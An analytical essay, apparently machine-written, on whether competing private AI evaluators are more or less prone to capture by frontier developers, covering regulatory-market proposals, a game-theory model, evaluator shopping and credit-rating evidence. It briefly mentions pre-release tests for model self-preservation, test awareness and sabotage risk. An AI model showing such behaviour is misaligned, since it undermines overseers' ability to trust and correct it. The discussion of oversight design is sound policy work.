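# Competition and Regulatory Capture in Private AI Evaluation

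## What private AI evaluators do and what capture means

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's systems or examines its safety practices. A few now work with the companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers, or developers for short), and several laws and bills would give their verdicts official weight. Many supporters of the arrangement want evaluators to compete for work, while many critics see this competition as the problem. They disagree about whether developers would find several competing evaluators harder or easier to capture than a single one.

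Competition among evaluators could make capture harder or easier. A developer that has won over one evaluator still faces the others, and an evaluator caught being lenient can lose business to a rival. Proposals for regulatory markets, in which government licenses private overseers and companies buy oversight from one of them, rest partly on this reasoning. But an evaluator that depends on developers for business has a reason to please them, and the more rivals it has, the easier it is to replace. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of an audit system for AI, lists competition for services, along with nondisclosure agreements and financial conflicts, among the things that may compromise auditors working for technology companies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what kind of verdict the evaluator gives and what the developer can do in response.

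### Tests, audits and judgements of risk

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. It uses "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is more formal than either, with a qualified party systematically examining an organisation's records, technology and activities to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. Any organisation outside the developer that does any of this work is an evaluator, even if it calls itself something else.

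The most familiar job is the capability test, in which the evaluator gives a model tasks under controlled conditions and records what it manages to do. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, has measured abilities ranging from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. Similar tests examine what a model tends to do when left to itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025, before its release, and looked for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation or an awareness of being under test. The AI Security Institute also varied key features of the test environments to check what was driving the behaviour. Some evaluators would like to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation firm Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The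 people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm, which is a reason to test during training.

A compliance audit asks whether the company does what the law, an industry standard or its own safety policy requires. The auditor needs governance records, interviews with staff and details of how the company uses its models internally, because prompting the model isn't enough to establish compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such work and place the best current practice at the first. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

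Evaluators also judge the overall risk by weighing the test results, the safeguards and the company's own arguments. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an example. Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sharply distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He doubts that one organisation needs to do both, since the skills differ, and finds it odd that widely cited papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* conflate them.

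His distinction also matters for capture because evaluators have more room to favour a company in a judgement than in a capability test, which a second team can rerun to compare the numbers. Outsiders often can't tell a lenient judgement from a correct one, particularly if it rests on confidential facts that the report leaves out. OpenAI sorts its external assessments into independent evaluations of risky capabilities, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts, none of which is an audit of whether the company follows its own rules.

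### Who does the work in late 2026

The evaluators differ a good deal in legal form. METR's *Privacy Notice* lists it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Transluce, which describes itself on the funding site Manifund as a non-profit AI lab, mostly builds automated tools for monitoring AI agents and testing their behaviour. Developers and governments use these tools.

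Apollo Research used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could meet (Apollo Research, 2026). It still evaluates models for developers, and a separate team now builds products to monitor AI coding agents. Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, but it is a borderline case because it specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which can inform a safety verdict but does not provide one. Ordinary contractors also do some of the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, whose head of AI complained that many evaluations measure performance and neglect issues such as how often a model introduces software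 vulnerabilities.

The main government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A guest on a Lawfare podcast described such institutes as government-backed scientific offices and counted ten worldwide, of which only the EU AI Office was a regulator. The British and American institutes have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues report, found safety problems that developers then fixed. Public and private evaluation are not fully separate, since the UK institute is among METR's funders and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical help.

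Whether these organisations are independent depends on how strictly the word is defined. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a developer. Under its terms, developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.

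A flat fee from the developer would pass this test, and so would the evaluator's hope of being hired again, which need not appear in any contract. Brundage and colleagues ask for more, including standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

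### What capture means

Academics usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, though it does not contain the phrase. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Industries want the state to use its coercive power on their behalf, through subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railroads most on short hauls, so if railroads were shaping the rules, limits should have been tighter where the average rail haul was short, and Stigler found that they were. Together with the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads, the length of haul accounted for about half the variation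 between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

Readers now closely associate Stigler with the term "regulatory capture", but he never used it in "The Theory of Economic Regulation", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The question he asked in that article has held up better than the rule he proposed. A ProMarket reassessment fifty years later used his famous statement of the rule as its first example of overclaiming, and Moss and Carpenter found that the more extreme diagnoses of capture are no longer supported by compelling evidence. They describe capture as varying in degree and kind.

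*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a literature review, gives two definitions that later writers borrow. The broad one, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention of any form. In the narrower one, paraphrased in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. The first seems too broad to be much use here, since it would include a company persuading a regulator to adopt a good rule. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing condition that industry influence must have produced an outcome against the public interest. For private evaluators, capture would mean reaching a verdict more favorable to the developer than the evidence warrants because of something the developer did or might do.

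The most obvious way an evaluator can depend on a developer is for money, which includes the prospect of the next contract as well as the current fee. Dependence for information is less visible. An honest evaluator can still reach the developer's conclusion if it sees only what the developer shows it. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this knowledge gap, fast innovation and concentrated resources among the reasons AI is especially prone to capture.

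Shared careers are a third route to capture. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. An evaluator who may later want a job at a developer has some reason to stay on good terms with it, but, as developers reply, people who have built these models are also well placed to test them.

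The last is a shared outlook, where the overseer has come to see things as the industry does. This doesn't require corruption, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, makes the same point about capture in general.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews to learn which channels AI companies use to influence American policymakers. The experts they interviewed came from government, universities and civil society, and none was then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, capture of academics in 10, management of information in 9, and the status of industry figures and capture of the media in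 7 each.

Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler had expected incumbents to seek strict rules that shut out rivals. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. The counts show what a small, non-random group of experts worried about before any of the jurisdictions discussed was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, but not how often the influence worked. The study covers private auditors only briefly, but one interviewee noted that they are invited to the same events as industry people and suspected "a bit of indirect influence".

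### An overseer that can lose its client

A private evaluator's clients can take their business elsewhere, which companies usually can't do with a public agency, even one that is slow, underfunded or beholden to the industry. A commenter on Buck's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, in the commenter's telling, stayed quiet about Enron's books because the client was too big to lose. A developer can put pressure on an evaluator without threatening anyone, because both sides know the contract comes up for renewal.

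Refusing fees helps only to a point, because an evaluator can still lose its access. Buck said this is mostly not a problem for Redwood, which doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Exclusion would be unfortunate, he said, but wouldn't threaten its existence. It probably would threaten the existence of an organisation that only tests unreleased models.

Capturing an evaluator is also a smaller and more private undertaking. In Stigler's account, an industry that wants favours from the state has to accept procedural delay, a say for outsiders, and a split of the benefits that favours its smaller firms. A developer dealing with an evaluator faces little of that and can act alone and for its own benefit. Brundage and colleagues write that the two usually sign a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing,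 scope and publication of the work.

If a private evaluator is captured, the damage may be limited to its clients, whereas the capture of a public agency can undermine oversight of a whole industry at once. But public bodies are not necessarily independent of the companies they oversee. When the White House was considering a working group on the review of AI models, Tech Policy Press published the objection that a group designed jointly with the companies under review would not be independent.

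A captured evaluator's findings may be worse than no findings, because others rely on them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Having several evaluators is not a sure remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to use more than one evaluator at a time and to let them report where they disagree. A developer that picks one evaluator from a list faces no such disagreement, and a longer list mainly gives it more options.

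A developer can gain influence at any of these points:

| Point of influence | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Choice | Hire the evaluator it expects to be lenient, or drop a strict one |
| Payment | Set the fee and decide whether to renew |
| Access | Limit the models, records and staff that the evaluator sees, or the time it has |
| Publication | Review, redact or delay the report |
| Staff and ownership | Hire the evaluator's people, invest in it or take a seat on its board |
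| Licensing | Lobby over who may evaluate and what standards they apply |
| Liability | Seek laws that turn a favourable verdict into a defence in court, or that shield careless evaluators from lawsuits |

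## The case for competition among licensed evaluators

The idea of letting licensed evaluators compete owes most to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and to Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when they first published it and later co-founded Anthropic. Their main concern in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) was that regulators could never match the money and talent going into AI, not that companies would capture them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They wanted to turn regulation into a business, so that investors would fund it and engineers would leave AI companies to work in it.

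In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), a revised version of a 2023 preprint, Hadfield and Clark also object that governments leave the details of AI rules to private standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards. They argue that what counts as a fair hiring algorithm is a political question, and that voters cannot hold the people who now decide it accountable. They found the standards hard to access, paying about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization under a licence that forbade sharing them.

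### How a regulatory market would work

The government first sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several organisations that can show that their methods achieve the outcome. Clark and Hadfield call them private regulators because, besides testing, they would write requirements, monitor compliance and, where the government allows it, collect fines. Every company in the field must sign a contract with one of them, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government audits the results and can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to a licence.

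Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since the licence requires all of them to achieve the outcome the government sets. A company that switches to a cheaper regulator should therefore get the same safety for less money. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. For example, it can count car crashes, and if the cars of one regulator's clients crash more often than those of other regulators' clients, the government has grounds to act.

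For the harder case of frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark use the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to reduce the risk that someone uses it to make biological weapons. The government would announce when it expects to license red-teaming companies and by when every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. An expert group would then judge whether each applicant's methods warrant "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state actors produce certain toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means, review the licence holders fairly often at first, and add more specific measures as it learned. Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofit evaluators either to raise much more philanthropic money or to become companies and seek investors. Apollo Research's conversion in January 2026 fits that expectation, although no licensing scheme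 prompted it.

But nobody can count the attacks that red-teaming prevented, so the expert group would mostly judge methods, and a lenient private regulator could look as good as a strict one for years. This makes price competition risky, because the cheapest way to produce a favourable report is to test less thoroughly.

### Why several overseers might be harder to capture

An agency that learns about an industry mainly from the industry is easy to mislead. Clark and Hadfield argue that having several private regulators gives the government several sources of data and expertise. If one says a safety improvement isn't feasible, the agency can check whether another has achieved it, which it couldn't do with a monopoly. This seems right for general questions about methods. It helps less with a particular developer, because if the developer has hired only one private regulator, the agency has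 only one outside account of its models.

Rivals also have a reason to watch each other. A private regulator that attracts clients by being lenient takes business from the honest ones, which gain if they can expose it. To do that, they would need to see its work. Clark and Hadfield suggest making private regulators hand over their test sets and results when a client leaves. This is meant to make switching easier, but it would also let the new regulator inspect what the old one did. However, companies unhappy with their regulator will more often be leaving a strict one for a lenient one, so the lenient regulator would tend to receive the strict one's files. A private regulator known for reporting its competitors might also put off customers.

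Another argument for licensing private regulators is that the government would have fewer organisations to supervise. Instead of regulating, say, 1,000 companies, it would supervise 5 or 10 private regulators and could look at each of them closely. This is persuasive for drones or hiring software, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. An agency that licensed ten private regulators for them could end up supervising more organisations than if it had regulated the developers directly.

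Clark and Hadfield also find the Medical Device Single Audit Program encouraging. Manufacturers pay a private auditor for one inspection, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. The programme observes some audits to check the auditors. Clark and Hadfield reason that an auditor that captured one government would be unlikely to capture five or six, and could lose business worldwide if its reputation suffered. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditors, some still on probation, and participation had grown from 222 manufacturing sites or firms in January 2017 to 2,711. The growth shows that manufacturers like the arrangement, but they would also like it if the audits were easy. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether the programme worked.

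### When the authors expect it to fail

Both papers list ways the market could fail. The most basic is a lack of customers. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, they can't support several private regulators, each of which needs more than one client and a real chance of losing some. A larger market can still fail if one private regulator dominates it, if the private regulators collude, or if switching between them costs too much. Clark and Hadfield would use competition law against dominance and collusion, and cap market share if necessary.

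Clark and Hadfield use legal services in England and Wales as an example of a market where switching regulators is hard. A 2007 law created a board that approves and supervises the regulators of lawyers, partly because an official review had found the professions "run by producers largely on behalf of producers". There are nine approved regulators, so there is nominally plenty of competition. But each regulates a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer can't change titles without long training. The regulators have felt little pressure and mostly carried on as before. Clark and Hadfield conclude that switching must be easy. But easy switching also makes it easier to leave a regulator for being too strict, which is probably the most awkward tension in the proposal.

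Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that private regulators trying to win AI companies' business may "collaborate with those companies to cheat on government goals". To prevent this, they rely on the government to check results and credibly threaten to withdraw licences. Without strong oversight, they write, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards, a lesson they take from the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

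Such oversight needs public money, which governments may not provide. The US Federal Aviation Administration let employees of aircraft manufacturers certify much of their companies' work. According to a government investigation cited by Clark and Hadfield, one inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these employees reviewed the work of only nine in fiscal year 2014. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX followed in 2018 and 2019. In a regulatory market, clients' fees would cover part of the cost of regulation, but the government would still have to pay for checks on the private regulators and recruit people who understand the technology well enough to do them.

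Hadfield and Clark add that the model "cannot fix a lack of political will" to regulate the technology industry. Legislators might also overreach after a serious accident by dictating technical details, and companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator. Finally, governments may rely on one another's oversight so that none does enough. This weakens the argument from medical devices, since having to capture six governments is not much of an obstacle if five of them rely on the sixth's oversight.

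### Making it voluntary

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight, proposed making it voluntary rather than mandatory. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a government commission licenses private bodies, and developers may ask one of them for certification. The private body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer against them once a year. In return, the developer is shielded from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) arising from other people's misuse of its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body oversees the whole company rather than individual models because models change almost weekly. Ball calls the approach he wants "macroprudential", a term from bank supervision for watching the stability of a whole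 financial system as well as the soundness of each bank.

Ball's proposal also changes who defines success. In Clark and Hadfield's proposal, the government sets the outcomes first. Ball's commission mainly checks that applicants are technically capable and independent, and it has no broad power to make rules. Lawmakers could add measurable targets later, once there is data on harm. Until then, the commission would have no official standard for deciding whether a private body had been negligent.

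Ball accepts that AI companies may capture a regulator, but he is at least as concerned about other groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, who could use a central agency to hold back a technology that threatens their incomes. Competing private bodies would give these groups no single place to apply pressure. Ball also expects competition to stop rules from growing steadily more complex and expensive. He therefore wants competition to reduce the burden on developers, which is what critics fear, and he needs something else to stop it from going too far.

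Ball's answer is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer it has certified loses the liability shield, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company would then avoid a private body known for leniency, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. It is clever, but it gets harder to use as the private body gains clients. A commission might well hesitate to strip several of the largest developers of protection at once. Clark and Hadfield describe a similar problem in the credit rating industry, where so many financial rules relied on ratings that the threat to withdraw an agency's approved status lost credibility.

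Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* combines the two proposals. A state or federal government sets goals for safety and risk, as in Clark and Hadfield's scheme, and authorises independent verification organisations (IVOs) to work out how to measure them. Developers join voluntarily, as in Ball's proposal. They gain a seal of approval and, if the state offers it, protection from tort claims. States could recognise one another's certifications, much as they do driver's licences, and a federal body could later take over setting the goals.

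Fathom is an advocate, so its reports are better evidence of what supporters intend than of what would happen. It says that its funding comes from philanthropists and that it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers. That removes one conflict of interest but doesn't make Fathom a neutral judge of its own idea. In February 2026 it held a workshop in Paris to advance IVOs, with Hadfield as the keynote speaker. Fathom's report on the workshop, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, describes a consensus among participants that AI needs a competitive market of independent verifiers, though people who attend such a workshop are presumably more likely than most to hold that view. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan federal discussion draft are converging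 on independent verification, but acknowledges that what it should look like is still open.

The workshop report also asserts that competition among IVOs "drives a race to the top on evaluations". Clark and Hadfield instead expect private regulators to compete on cost, above a minimum that the government enforces, though they allow that good publicity or a temporary exclusive share of the market could reward those that raise standards. A race to the top needs customers who want stricter evaluation. The workshop report concedes that industry demand for independent assurance is not yet strong enough and that venture capitalists are reluctant to invest. Fathom hopes that legal protection, better insurance cover and an advantage over competitors will create the demand.

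Whether participation is mandatory matters for capture because it determines what a developer can do if it dislikes a strict evaluator. Under a mandatory scheme it has to find another licensed one, while under a voluntary scheme it can also go without. Ball counts this as a strength, since it tests private governance against the existing law. But developers then need a reason to hire an evaluator, and if the main reward is protection from lawsuits, its value depends on how much they fear being sued. A critic in The Dispatch pointed out that this makes reforming liability law counterproductive, because the law has to stay inconvenient enough to drive companies into the scheme. The critic also expected governments to stop keeping up with the technology once private bodies were doing the work.

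### A model of the regulators' incentives

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked which government payments would lead private regulators to do good work. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something new. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government outside the game sets the payments.

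Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. Investing costs 1 unit and gives it a chance *p<sub>h</sub>* of catching an unsafe company (0.6 in most of the results). A regulator that doesn't invest pays nothing and catches nobody. Companies see what their regulator has chosen and then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company can develop safely always, never, or only when its regulator has invested. Safety costs 1 unit. Skipping it makes development *s* times faster but carries a risk *p<sub>r</sub>* of a disaster that destroys the company's gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

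Let *B* be the long-term value of the market and *W* the time that safe development takes. Leaving out short-term sales, two safe companies each earn on average *B*/2*W* − 1, and two unsafe companies that nobody catches each earn (1 − *p<sub>r</sub>*)*sB*/2*W*. In the paper's main example *B*/*W* is 100, *s* is 1.5 and *p<sub>r</sub>* is 0.6, so the safe companies earn 49 each and the unsafe ones 30 each. If nobody catches it, a company that skips safety while its rival doesn't can expect 60, and the rival loses 1. Each company therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 49. Bova and colleagues use "dilemma zone" for the range of values where companies choose to be unsafe even though society would be better off if they were safe. If a regulator has a 0.6 chance of catching it, a company that skips safety against a safe rival expects only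 about 44, less than the 49 it would get by being safe.

A good regulator is thus valuable, but someone has to make it worth the cost. The paper compares two kinds of payment. A bounty rewards the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, and the government takes it back if it finds that the regulator missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's earnings per company come out as follows:

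| What companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies respond to it. Once a regulator invests, the companies watching it become safe. The regulator then has nobody to catch and has spent 1 unit for nothing, so it stops investing and the companies become unsafe again. The example is a little unfair to bounties, since 1.2 units wouldn't cover the regulator's costs even if every company were reckless, while a bounty above about 1.67 would. But no bounty, however large, would pay anything to a regulator whose investment had led its clients to behave well.

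Vigilant payments reward regulators for deterring unsafe companies. When companies watch whether a regulator invests in good testing, one that invests keeps its payment and nets 0.2, while one that doesn't lets an unsafe company through and earns nothing. In general, the payment must exceed the extra cost of good testing divided by 1 − *p<sub>l</sub>*², where *p<sub>l</sub>* is a poor regulator's chance of catching a violation. The model sets that chance at zero, so any payment above 1 unit is enough. The scheme still isn't stable, because if companies become safe out of habit, a regulator that doesn't invest earns 1.2 and one that does earns only 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe companies eventually return. Vigilant payments therefore make good regulation much more common in the dilemma zone, but not universal.

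Bova and colleagues also object to bounties because a regulator paid per violation may exaggerate or invent violations, and developers may treat it as an enemy. They add that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the most credit, and so the most future work, to regulators that report unsafe behaviour. This could apply to real evaluators, who get more attention for an alarming finding than for a year in which their clients behaved well.

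The paper varies the risk of disaster from 0 to 1 and the speed advantage from 1 to 5, with punishments ranging from excluding an unsafe company from the race to only slowing it to a safe company's pace. None of these values is estimated from actual AI companies. A detection rate of about 0.6 works best, because a higher one also deters risks that the model counts as worth taking. That result depends on the basic model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. Using an illustrative risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage for large language models, the paper concludes that a regulatory market would mainly bring overregulation. Few people would accept a 50% risk of disaster for that advantage if it could hurt anyone else. When the model includes harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefits, the market looks much more useful, and the paper no longer treats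 overregulation as an important concern when such harm is large enough.

The paper also compares the market with direct regulation by a government that detects violations equally well. The government does better in the dilemma zone, where it deters every unsafe company. It does worse outside that zone because the paper assumes that the government never stops investing, whereas private regulators give up when testing doesn't pay. The market's advantage there comes from that assumption, and a public agency that could adjust its effort might do just as well.

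The model's largest omission on capture is that companies don't choose their regulators. The model assigns them, so no company can leave a strict regulator and no regulator can win clients by being lenient. The model also leaves out bribes and collusion, and assumes the government can discover what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model capture, and they expect that companies in a free market would probably pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. They still think a regulatory market would resist capture better than a public regulator, because even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators it might work with. But a company that needs only one regulator's approval doesn't have to collude with most of them.

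## What happens when developers choose their own evaluator

A developer that needs only one favourable verdict can sometimes get it without colluding. If evaluators are likely to disagree, the developer can ask several of them and publish the report it likes best. This practice, called evaluator shopping, can work even when no evaluator is lenient, as long as evaluators sometimes make mistakes and the developer chooses which reports to publish.

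### Shopping among honest evaluators

Suppose an unsafe system fails any one assessment with probability 0.8, and evaluators' mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of getting an undeserved pass. If it hires *n* evaluators and shows only the best verdict, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, because the developer gets no pass only if every evaluator fails the system. The chance is 49% with three evaluators and 67% with five, even if nobody lies or lowers a standard.

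The published report also becomes less informative. Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that each independent assessment passes a safe system with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If the developer consulted one evaluator, a pass means an 80% chance that the system is safe. If the developer consulted five and published the best verdict, a pass means only about a 60% chance, not much better than the initial 50%. Readers who don't know about the other four assessments will still believe it is 80%.

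The same evaluators would give a more reliable verdict if the developer had to publish every report. With three published reports and a majority rule, an unsafe system would get through about 10% of the time, half as often as with one evaluator. Supporters of competition are therefore right that several evaluators can be better than one, provided the developer can't pick among their reports. Requiring a pass from all three would let through fewer than 1% of unsafe systems but block nearly half of the safe ones.

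Real evaluators probably don't make independent mistakes. If they all run the same tests, they will tend to catch and miss the same problems, so a developer gains little by trying another evaluator. Shopping works best when evaluators use different methods, even though that variety is otherwise a good reason to have more than one evaluator. It also works better when each assessment is less accurate. If every evaluator caught 95% of unsafe systems and their mistakes were independent, an unsafe system would pass at least one of five evaluations only 23% of the time.

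Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled the problem for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The agencies in their model honestly report what they find, but the issuer (the company selling the debt) can shop for ratings, comparing them before deciding which to publish. When the debt is more complex, issuers shop more and the published ratings are biased further upward. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) found that shopping can make two competing agencies worse for investors than a monopoly, even though two ratings could in principle give investors more information than one.

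Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledging in 2008 that the practice was common: "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired". Agencies typically earned their fee only if the issuer published the rating, so an issuer could approach several at little cost. An AI developer might have to pay for each assessment whatever the result. In the example above, an unsafe system needs five assessments on average to get a pass. At $5 million each, they would cost $25 million, which would do little to deter a company that spends billions on research.

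### When leniency pays

An evaluator that finds a serious problem may have to choose between reporting it and keeping the client. Let *f* be the fee it earns only if it gives a pass, *p* the chance that someone later discovers the pass was undeserved, and *V* the value of the future business it would then lose. Giving an undeserved pass is profitable on average when *f* > *pV*.

Suppose an evaluator can earn a $5 million fee by being lenient, with a 20% chance of discovery. If discovery would cost it $40 million of future business, its expected loss from leniency is $8 million, so honesty is more profitable. If new rivals halve the future business it can expect, the expected loss falls to $4 million and leniency becomes more profitable, even though the evaluator's staff, methods and client haven't changed.

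In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency posts a fee, privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and it has no reason to publish a bad one. The agency therefore rates everything as good whenever the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. The fee it can charge depends partly on how many investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues expect more of these trusting investors in a boom, when there are also fewer defaults to expose an inflated rating, so the agency then has a stronger incentive to inflate.

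Their model gives less support to the claim that rivals make agencies dishonest. Competition reduces fees as well as future business. If the fee in the example fell to $2.5 million while the future business halved, honesty would still be more profitable. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's future business consists of future fees, the condition for honesty is the same with one agency as with two. In the model, competition does its harm by helping issuers shop for ratings, and an honest duopoly is still better than a dishonest monopoly.

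Competition therefore makes leniency worthwhile only if rivals take away an evaluator's future work faster than they push down its current fee. This is plausible in AI evaluation. Besides the fee, an evaluation takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release, so evaluators may compete more on speed and convenience than on price. The developer may also reward a pass with continued access to its models rather than a fee.

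Large clients add to the pressure, because an evaluator that gives one a failing result may lose years of future fees as well as the current fee. Bolton and colleagues show that a rating agency is more prone to inflate the ratings of an issuer that brings it more business. They cite He, Qian and Strahan (2009), who found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to large issuers of structured products, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined a sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals. An evaluator of frontier models would have fewer than 12 potential clients.

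### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

Credit ratings are an obvious place to look for evidence, since the companies being rated usually pay the agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. Fitch, founded in 1913, remained much smaller until it began to expand through mergers in 1997. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

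Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in finance and insurance it rose only from 30% to 36%. Becker and Milbourn used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) to study how the two incumbents, Moody's and S&P, responded. If competition lowers quality, the incumbents' ratings should have deteriorated most where Fitch gained most.

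Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one firm in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. After they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics and changing finances, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and was statistically weaker. When Fitch's share was higher, the incumbents' ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields, the returns that investors demand for holding the debt.

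The third measure was how well ratings predicted default. In one specification, when Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. When Fitch's share was high (at the 75th percentile), they were only 2.2 times as likely. This is the most troubling result, because ratings are meant to separate risky borrowers from safe ones.

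Shopping is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't escape a poor rating by declining to pay for it. The incumbents also tended to give slightly lower ratings to individual bonds that Fitch rated, the opposite of the pattern across industries. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that the incumbents took less care of their reputations because they had less future profit to protect, which is a lower *V* in the honesty condition.

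Becker and Milbourn tested another explanation, that Fitch might have grown in industries where default was already hard to predict. Accounting ratios predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. They also reran the analysis using a forecast of Fitch's growth based only on its 1995 market shares, so that later events in an industry couldn't influence the measure of competition.

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved industry effects. Such effects could produce the earlier pattern without any leniency. For instance, an industry might have been getting safer in ways that don't show up in accounting data, which could have both attracted Fitch and led every agency to give better ratings. Becker and Milbourn had allowed for permanent differences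 between industries, so the dispute is presumably about differences that change over time. The evidence from corporate bonds is best treated as contested, and the default figures shouldn't be cited without the 2015 paper.

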